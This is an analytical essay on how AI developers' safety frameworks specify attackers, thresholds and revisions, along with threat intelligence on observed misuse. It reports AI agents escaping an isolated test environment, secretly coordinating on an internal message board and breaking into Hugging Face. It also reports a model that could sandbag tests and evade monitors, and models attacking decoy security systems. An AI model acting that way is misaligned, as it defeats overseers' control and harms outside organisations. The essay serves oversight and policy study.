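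Meta states that its scenarios distinguish between high- and low-skill attackers, but the cyber scenarios don't. They compare the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Unless a scenario specifies the attacker, it is hard to know which savings matter. Cutting the cost of an attack from $10 million to $1 million could make it affordable for a criminal gang, while a state agency might have paid the higher price anyway.

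The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks. The Forum's list includes an older Anthropic entry about models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the updates it listed from then until May didn't add a cyber threshold. The company still blocks some cybersecurity work in its public models, but outsiders can't tell from the policy's thresholds when a model's hacking ability would require such safeguards.

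### Why the user's skill matters less

Suppose an attack has ten steps. A skilled hacker completes each one nine times in ten, and a beginner three times in ten. Working alone, the hacker finishes the attack about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰) and the beginner about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). Now suppose that a model takes over some of the steps and does them equally well for either user. If *k* steps remain for the person, the hacker is more likely to succeed than the beginner by a factor of

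(0.9 / 0.3)ᵏ = 3ᵏ.

With all ten steps left to the person, the hacker is about 59,000 times as likely to succeed. With one step left, the factor is three, and with none left, the two have the same chance. (The figures are invented and treat the steps as independent.)

A threshold for attacks "without human intervention" describes the last case, so it hardly needs to specify the user's skill. At OpenAI's High level, a person may still have to do part of the work, so leaving out the user is a more serious gap. The user's skill can also matter under the first half of the Critical definition. A model can meet that half just by finding flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, and somebody may still have to use that code against a target.

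Once skill stops limiting success, attackers differ mainly in motive, access and scale. A beginner with a grudge who can get the model and pay to run it could be as dangerous as a professional. The Forum points out that expertise and working hours limit human attackers, while an autonomous system can attack many targets at once without stopping. For example, if each run costs $1,000 and succeeds 1 percent of the time, a person with $10,000 can expect 0.1 successes and a group with $1 million can expect ten.

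Finding flaws may already be affordable for a criminal group. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had written working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises other press reports, puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. The total is close to the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate. But OpenAI ran the search itself, with a model few people can use, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

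Laboratory tests may also make the user's skill seem less important than it is. The Forum notes that the simulated networks have no defenders, and that many exercises specify exactly what the model must capture. A real attacker also has to choose a target, respond when defenders notice the attack, and collect the money without getting caught. If the model can't do these things, *k* is above zero outside the laboratory even if it was zero in the test.

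Most frameworks say little about experienced state hackers, although the Forum thinks they may be able to cause the greatest harm. It suggests that these hackers may gain less from the models at first and pay more attention to international norms. It also leaves open how to compare a small benefit to many novices with a large benefit to one attacker. A threshold that doesn't specify an attacker could cover both cases, but it doesn't help an evaluator weigh them.

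### Trusted users instead of an assumed attacker

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its unreleased Astra model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

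OpenAI based the designation on tests of the model and assessments led by experts. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it found a way to take over a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer.

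These tests don't need a group of novices to stand in for the attacker, so a developer can run them much faster than an uplift trial. But they leave some doubt about how much people contributed. OpenAI explained the Critical level as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than the framework's "without human intervention". An attack in which a person helped with two of the ten steps in the earlier example would satisfy the weaker wording, even though the person's skill would still change the chance of success ninefold.

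GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit flaws, followed on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it was first available only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier of OpenAI's access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the Blue tier for most defenders and reserves Red for authorised security testing with specially trained models. When the tiers began in August, Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

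The access tiers can matter more than the difference in ability between two models. In one test of attacks on remote computers, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

These rules limit access to listed users instead of assessing how skilled an attacker might be. SecurityBrief UK describes identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements that users must make. Individual users must also log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

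The list of approved users still depends on an assumed attacker, though OpenAI hasn't published a description of one. This attacker could pass the identity check under a false name, bribe an approved user or take over an account. A longer list gives him more opportunities. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account, attackers will get in about three times a year. Thousands of security professionals already take part in Daybreak, though far fewer can use GPT-6 Cyber.

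The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers object that the limits on Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The objection is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as capable as Blue. If only a Critical model can find a particular flaw, restricting access to that model gives the software's maker time to fix it.

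### The Hugging Face break-in

A list of trusted users does not protect against an attack that starts inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model other than Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the agents escaped their isolated environment through a software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and other services while looking for a solution to the test.

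The agents had also created a message board inside OpenAI's network without the staff's knowledge, and what they posted there led to the attack. OpenAI took days to discover the break-in.

After the fact, one could write an actor profile for these agents that lists advanced hacking skills, the use of OpenAI's computers, a way to share information and the aim of solving a test. But none of the misuse profiles describes such an attacker, and uplift doesn't apply because no person was trying to break in.

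The timing of the safeguards was also a problem. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, a level at which its framework calls for safeguards before release, but the break-in happened during an internal test. That test did not use the safeguards OpenAI had on its public products at the time. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

### Malicious users and unauthorised actions

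In its September announcement, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two pathways to severe cyber harm. To counter malicious users, it trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, screens conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI isolates its training systems, trains the model to respect restrictions and uses monitors that can stop it.

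The separation is useful because a safeguard can work well on one pathway and do nothing on the other. For example, an identity check can't stop an agent that has no outside user, and isolating the training network doesn't help against a customer with a stolen account. A monitor that blocks attacks on unapproved targets can help on both pathways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

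Ordinary security work can also go wrong without a malicious user. A vetted customer might ask a model to attack the customer's own network, and the model might also break into a supplier's server. In OpenAI's tests for this kind of mistake, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved targets 99.93 percent of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber avoided it every time with the instructions that OpenAI uses in the product. Without those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber would still attack the wrong target about 70 times in 100,000 similar tasks, and GPT-5.6 Cyber would do so about 5,500 times.

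OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but a model can avoid every decoy and still be unreliable. A model that misbehaved in 3 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 independent runs (0.97¹⁰⁰). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, so success on a similar test would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in new situations.

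### Whether an AI agent is an insider

Nuclear security already has a category for attackers who have access to the facility, and Anthropic's policy uses similar language. Anthropic plans to check its records for, among other things, worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

The agents in the break-in resembled insiders in several ways. OpenAI had given them access to its computers, so defences against outsiders did not stop them. Agents that shared useful information resembled passive insiders, and those that attacked resembled active ones. Some remedies for insiders also apply to agents, such as limiting what each can reach, recording what it does and requiring a second approval for dangerous actions.

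But a second approval protects much less if the approver is another copy of the same model, because both copies may have the same blind spot and fail together, like the two pumps that shared a cable. Copying also makes large groups easy to create. A nuclear plant might prepare for one or a few disloyal employees, but a developer may have thousands of agents running at once.

Screening a model also differs from screening a person. American nuclear plants use background checks and psychological evaluations to make a violent insider less likely. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough, for now, against insider misuse at its cyber threshold, but background checks only work on people. The nearest equivalent for a model is testing its behaviour. Before giving a model access, a developer can test it with thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, which no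 employer could do with a guard. The developer can also read the model's written reasoning. However, OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes evade monitors while carrying out sabotage.

The threat of prison may deter an employee, but it has no obvious equivalent for an agent. An agent may also attack without a grievance or bribe, since the July attack grew out of a task that OpenAI had set. A nuclear insider mainly endangers the site where he works, whereas these agents used OpenAI's systems to attack other companies. The developer therefore has to prevent attacks launched from its systems as well as attacks on them.

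For these reasons, an AI agent is better treated as a separate type of adversary than as an unusual employee. Developers' thresholds for loss of control already describe part of this adversary. OpenAI's highest tier concerns a model that can avoid detection and acquire resources despite active countermeasures. Meta's scenarios include a model that disables its monitors, and Google DeepMind has a level for models that might significantly undermine human control. These thresholds cover skill and stealth but leave out how many copies of the model there are, how the copies communicate and which outside systems they can reach.

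### Naming the threat actor in cyber scenarios

The Forum's advice to its members is more detailed than most of their thresholds. The Forum recommends scenarios that "specify the threat actor", along with the flaw, the methods, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It also advises developers to state the tools, skills and resources the attack requires and the attacker's intent, then link the scenarios to tests and update them after incidents. Companies may already do this internally.

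The Forum published its advice in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in. The attackers it describes range from novices to state-level hacking groups and don't include an AI agent acting without orders, but the same format could describe such an agent. A scenario might assume 1,000 copies of a model that can message one another, have one route to the internet and get a higher score for solving a security puzzle. If nobody checks on them for two days, the developer has to rely on automatic monitors. The developer could stage this scenario with decoy targets, measure how long the monitors take to stop the first attack, and repeat the exercise with more copies or a second route out.

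## Who sets and revises the actor profiles

AI companies write the actor profiles that determine when their own models need stronger safeguards. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company leaders or internal committees approve the rules, while outside experts and governments give advice, test models or comment afterwards. A company can therefore correct a bad profile within weeks, but it can also change one that its newest model is about to meet, and it can be hard to tell which it has done. For example, Anthropic's profile for new chemical and biological weapons has had three wordings since March 2025, and the latest took effect two weeks before Anthropic announced a difficult verdict.

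### Approval inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy, propose changes to that policy. The board of directors approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text and a list of changes no later than the day the new text takes effect, but the procedure has no period for public comment beforehand.

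Under Anthropic's March 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive also decides how to resolve any unintended ambiguity in the text, which Anthropic promised to try to clarify in the next update. The same two people make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve a new threshold, but it normally learns how they have applied it only after they have decided.

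At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds and reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework. Leadership then decides, and the board can overrule it. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, an internal AGI Safety Council was to periodically review how the company applied the framework.

Outsiders contribute mainly information. Anthropic based its 2025 thresholds partly on commissioned research, discussions with specialists, forecasts and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. It also kept a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that concerned it most, which it planned to share with the Forum and with government AI safety institutes. The list was a little like the details that the NRC withholds from the public, except that the company wrote it and government bodies could only read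 it and comment. The NRC writes its details itself, and nuclear operators have to follow them.

Governments have also tested models before release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The model scored below human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when it could use specialised software. Results like these help a company judge how close a model is to a threshold, but the company still decides which attacker the threshold describes.

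### Details that disappeared in 2026

Anthropic's description of a beginner used to be more precise. In March 2025, the threshold for known weapons was called CBRN-3 and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumed attackers with a basic scientific background, funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. It compared what they could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources available in 2023.

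Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite kept the attacker's scientific background in the threshold but dropped the funding, the one-year time limit and the baseline. CB-1 therefore no longer specifies how long the attacker can work. The rewrite also limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Some of the dropped detail may have moved to Anthropic's risk reports, which describe its threat models at greater length, but an evaluator who relies on the policy alone now has less detail.

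The description of thieves changed in a similar way. The March 2025 policy required ASL-3 security to stop groups including activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's reason for excluding them was that further tests should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm.

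That list came closer to a design basis threat than most of what developers publish now, because it named both the adversaries it covered and those it excluded, and explained why it divided them that way. Anthropic widened the exclusions on 14 May 2025. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

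Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised a different change at the time of that release. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests it had also promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Obsolete noted that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the page did.

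Anthropic had disclosed part of this in March, in the list of changes at the end of its policy. It said it would no longer define the tests for each level in advance, because doing so would add unnecessary complexity. But few people read the last page of a policy, and the board had already approved the change by the time it was published.

### Three wordings of the strongest profile

Anthropic first described a highly capable group of weapon-makers in March 2025, in a threshold called CBRN-4. The table below compares it with the two versions of CB-2. The May 2026 wording is still in force because Anthropic's July update did not change it.

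| Version | Assumed attacker | What the model must do | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially uplift their weapons development, for example through new designs or much faster work | Not given | The world of 2023 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly help them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Not given |
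| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Take the place of a world-leading specialist, from design to release | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |

The February version widened the range of attackers by counting private groups with expert help as well as state programmes. But it also added a requirement that the weapon be able to do far more damage than a pandemic that killed millions of people. A model that helped a state make an ordinary nerve agent much faster might have met the 2025 wording, but not the February wording.

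The May version changed the threshold in both directions. Taking a specialist's place is more demanding than giving significant help, and the model now has to make up for the missing specialist at every stage. A model that halved the time a team needed might have met either of the earlier wordings but would not necessarily meet the new one, because a team that already had its specialist would work faster without the model replacing anyone.

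On the other hand, the required level of harm fell from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it, so more weapons count. The fixed 2023 baseline also makes the threshold easier to reach than a comparison with last year's models would. The May wording is therefore weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed, mostly in February 2026. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected a model that reached CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 safeguards, and it applied the "cannot rule out" rule. In February, as Zhang reported, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect the same month. It replaced the threshold and presented the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would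 support the rewrite regardless of what the tests of Opus 4.6 found.

### The verdict on Mythos 5

Anthropic explained the May wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change took effect. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the passage. Anthropic said the new text clarified what it had always intended. It believed that its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

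Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5. The company judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The February threshold applied to models that could "significantly help threat actors", wording similar enough that Mythos 5 might have met it.

Some evidence supports calling the change a clarification. In an appendix to its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to raise people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team, which is close to the idea of a model that replaces elite expertise. So Anthropic did not invent the idea for Mythos 5, and it was at least 14 months old when it returned in the May wording.

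But Anthropic's assurance about its earlier arguments means only that any past model below the old threshold was also below the new one. That would be true if the new threshold were simply harder to reach. To show that the change made no difference, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one. Mythos 5 is the model for which this matters, and the system card for Opus 4.8 could not settle the question because it concerned earlier models.

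Mythos 5 appears to satisfy the part of the February wording about the attacker, because well-resourced threat actors are still threat actors and the moderately resourced team was only an example. "Significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean much the same. That leaves the kind of weapon and the harm it could do. If Anthropic meant that Mythos 5 could significantly help a team make and deploy a weapon far worse than COVID-19, the model met the February threshold. If the help applied only to lesser weapons, or to a few steps that would not get the team to a working weapon, it did not.

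The weaknesses that Anthropic later cited in its verdict on Mythos 5.1 fit the second reading. A team relying on such a model might work faster and still fail to produce anything worse than a known agent. Anthropic might therefore have reached the same verdict under the old text, but a "no" would have been harder to defend. It would have had to explain why significant uplift to capable attackers did not amount to significant help with the weapons in question. Under the new text, Anthropic only had to argue that the model could not replace a leading specialist.

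The phrase "without safeguards" doesn't settle the matter either way, since both wordings concern what a model can do before the developer adds protections.

Anthropic had less to gain from a "no" than it might seem, because its own commitments increase only modestly at CB-2 and it has not promised to withhold a model that crosses the threshold. But a "yes" would have required it to discuss in its next risk report whether it met the stricter standard it recommends for the industry. Publicly admitting that it fell short would have been embarrassing, and customers, investors and regulators might have reacted.

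The timing of the change is weak evidence about motive. A company trying to avoid crossing a threshold would change the wording as a model approached it, but an honest company probably would too, because vague wording causes little trouble until a model is close enough for the details to matter. Anthropic could have helped outsiders tell these motives apart by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings and publishing both results. If the results had agreed, outsiders would not have had to trust that the change was a "clarification".

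### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, had four levels instead of two. A model reached Medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help with making a known weapon. It reached High if it helped someone with basic training (such as an introductory undergraduate biology course) make a weapon, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. It reached Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it would let anyone make a known one.

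Version 2, from April 2025, removed several of these attackers:

| Attacker and weapon | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, known | Medium | No level |
| Basic training, known | High | High, with a 2021 baseline |
| Expert, new | High | No level, unless the weapon is highly dangerous |
| Expert, new and highly dangerous | Critical | Critical |
| Anyone, known | Critical | No separate level |

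The skilled group with a known weapon, which is missing from OpenAI's current thresholds, was therefore in the beta. Removing it made little difference to releases, because the beta allowed OpenAI to release a model rated Medium. The change for experts with new weapons matters more. Under the beta, OpenAI could not release a model that enabled an expert to develop any new weapon until safeguards brought the risk down. Under version 2, such a model has to wait for safeguards only if the weapon is highly dangerous or the model also helps novices enough to reach High. Most models that help experts this much would probably help novices too.

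Dropping "anyone" from Critical had a similar effect. The beta would have required much stricter treatment for a model that let a person with no training make a known weapon than for one that helped a biology student. Version 2 puts both at High. OpenAI also stopped tracking radiological and nuclear weapons in this category. But version 2 made the novice threshold more definite by setting a 2021 baseline, where the beta had not named a year.

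OpenAI is now working on another version, which it announced in August 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. It gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating on 5 November, so the 2025 levels were apparently still in use then. The break-in had no human attacker, so a new version that only adjusted the novice and expert profiles would not address the kind of attack that prompted it.

Google DeepMind seems to have switched from classifying actors by skill to classifying them by resources. Its first framework, from 2024, appears to have distinguished amateurs from experts, while the April 2026 version refers to "low to medium resourced actors" at both of its levels for weapons. If so, the change puts a postdoctoral virologist with no money in the same group as a beginner with no money, although the beginner would need far more help from a model. The newer wording may suit a company that regards laboratories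 and supplies as the main obstacle. But it makes test results harder to compare across versions, because a trial that recruited amateurs would not show how much a model helps a poorly funded expert.

### How a regulator changes the assumed attacker

Congress required the NRC to consider a list of factors when it rewrote its design basis threat in 2005, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams, help from several employees, large explosives and attacks from the air. The NRC could leave some of them out of the final description, as it did with aircraft. It published a draft, collected comments and explained its decisions in the final rule. Plant operators could not change the description to avoid failing an inspection.

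If Anthropic had followed this procedure in May, it would have published the new CB-2 wording as a proposal. Biologists could have asked why a model has to replace a specialist, rather than just speed one up, to meet the threshold, and the company would have had to answer before the wording took effect. A statutory list of factors could have required the company to consider attackers with a year to work, or a state programme using a front company, even if it then excluded them.

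Companies can reasonably reply that this would be too slow. The NRC took more than five years after the September 2001 attacks to finish its rule, while Anthropic replaced the February wording in three months. AI models improve so quickly that a profile from 2021 might describe an attacker nobody worries about any more, or miss one that has become dangerous. Company staff also know things a regulator may not, such as what unreleased models can do and which tests are no longer informative.

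These are good arguments for letting companies propose changes, but weaker ones for letting them approve their own proposals. A regulator could accept a change within weeks and hold a fuller review later, much as the NRC issued orders in 2003 and wrote the general rule afterwards. Even those orders took 19 months, because the NRC had to analyse the threat and consult people, but a company that had already done the analysis could share it with the regulator. Giving officials access to the test results would also solve part of the knowledge problem.

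A separate regulator does not guarantee independence. GAO found that industry comments appeared to influence the NRC, but it could reach that finding because the analysts' drafts, the industry's comments and the commissioners' votes were on record in separate places. At Anthropic, the equivalent discussion takes place inside one company. The only explanation in the list of changes for May is that the new wording is meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

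Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Until third parties take on that role, the company could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote on changes to thresholds instead of consulting it. Outside reviewers already need the trust's approval, a requirement added in April 2026.

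### What outside reviewers can see

Some outsiders judge the frameworks from their published text. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI scored companies on 65 criteria and found that none had strong practices. Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind since the previous round in October 2024. Google DeepMind objected that the scores left out some of its safety work. Ratings like these can shame a company into describing a vague profile more fully, but they cannot show whether the company applies the profile honestly, because most of the evidence is internal.

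METR has had much more access. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The review used unpublished material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) issued both the original review and an updated one in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. So an outside reviewer can apparently get a company to change its written case, even without the power to reject it.

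In October, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data and model architecture.

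METR published a separate investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, and read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. With this access, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development. METR also said that redactions limited how precisely it could explain its estimates.

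Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason resembles the NRC's case for keeping attack details secret, but the first is a business interest, and a reader of the redacted report can't easily tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

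The investigation led to a dispute over a threshold, much like the one over CB-2. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two forms, one of which requires that AI progress double in speed and that automation plausibly explain much of the increase. Anthropic had clarified this wording in April and revised it in July. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

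The range of 1.3 to 3 leaves room for Anthropic to disagree, but because the threshold contains a number, outsiders can at least see what the disagreement is about. With CB-2, two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had "functionally" replaced a specialist.

A full external review can become mandatory only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold, so the company decides whether it must submit to a review that might contradict it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review itself, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

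METR is also not entirely independent of the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but its research depends on free access to AI companies' models. A company could withdraw that access after a harsh report. METR has still criticized Anthropic, which suggests that this risk has not silenced it so far.

Both of METR's reviews concerned automated research, so neither tested the judgment that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. Reviewers of that judgment would need a biologist's knowledge and access to the trial results. They could start by applying the February and May wordings to the same evidence.

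## What developers report about observed misuse

Developers publish threat intelligence reports about malicious users they have detected and banned. These reports are the main public evidence of who misuses AI models now, which anyone revising an actor profile would want to know. They mostly describe criminals, state hackers and propagandists, and since September 2026 they have also included scientists whose research could serve a weapons programme. The reports are good evidence that a kind of attacker exists, but they don't reliably indicate how common it is.

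### How a case gets into a report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company usually handles suspected misuse. It learns of suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public information. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve safeguards. They may also share the findings with governments, other companies or the public.

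One case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Because the research was meant for a military institute, staff investigated further. They found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days.

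Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. OpenAI also publishes selected case studies. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. But a network can be one account or hundreds. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the Russian and Iranian operations it reported on in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

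Google and Microsoft also see attacks from the victims' side. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, bases its reports on misuse of Google's Gemini models, its own research and break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) draws on security data from products with billions of users. Both can therefore find attackers who use someone else's model, although they may not see what the attackers asked it to do. Anthropic sees the requests made to its own models but often has to rely on others to learn what happened afterwards.

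### Cases from a beginner to a state agency

The cases below span a wide range of skill. Anthropic labels groups with "GTG" numbers.

| Case | Actor | Task | What the model did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, August 2025 | Criminal with basic coding skills | Make ransomware and sell it | Generated the ransomware | He offered it for sale |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | One politically motivated hacker | Break into European parties, media and think tanks | Helped write an exploit, and ran agents that examined targets | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
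| ShinyHunters affiliates, reported September 2026 | Suspected members of a known criminal collective | Steal data and demand payment | Nearly all the work in one theft | Data from about 200 customers of one software company |
| GTG-1002, disclosed November 2025 | Suspected state-sponsored group | Espionage | Up to 90 percent of tactical steps | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
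| GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | Hackers linked to the Russian state | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine | Carried out parts of the break-ins, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Mail from at least eight organisations |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the ransomware seller and a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the more recent ShinyHunters data extortion cases, one affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted victims, but the attackers had already taken a great deal of data.

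*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes GTG-1002, a case in which a model carried out an attack. The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys from inside the network and used them to reach other systems. It then prepared tens of thousands of records for download. People set the overall direction and controlled the final download.

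AI CERTs, a certification company, attributes the 90 percent figure to Anthropic and adds that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Even if the figure is right, a beginner might not have been able to do the same, because the remaining steps may have depended on the operators' skill.

The Russian case has more outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to direct guests to malware. This supports Anthropic's description of the attack, though not its estimate of how much the model contributed. A person chose each of the group's targets.

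### Novices, professionals and states

Few of the hackers in these cases are novices. The ransomware seller comes closest. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team that targeted about 50 organisations, included two undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. One of the team's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in one month. Amazon's profile of an attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking might fit these students, but it would understate what they could do with a team of AI agents.

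The politically motivated hacker is similarly hard to place on RAND's scale. He worked alone, and his campaign ran for a month using stolen access keys, so it resembled OC2 in staff and time. Yet he broke into 14 organisations, found a previously undocumented way to take over WordPress sites, and built a search service that exposed supporters of a political movement. His targets were probably much easier to break into than an AI developer, so the case does not show that an OC2 attacker could steal a model's weights. But it suggests that the number of people in an operation is becoming a weaker guide to what it can do.

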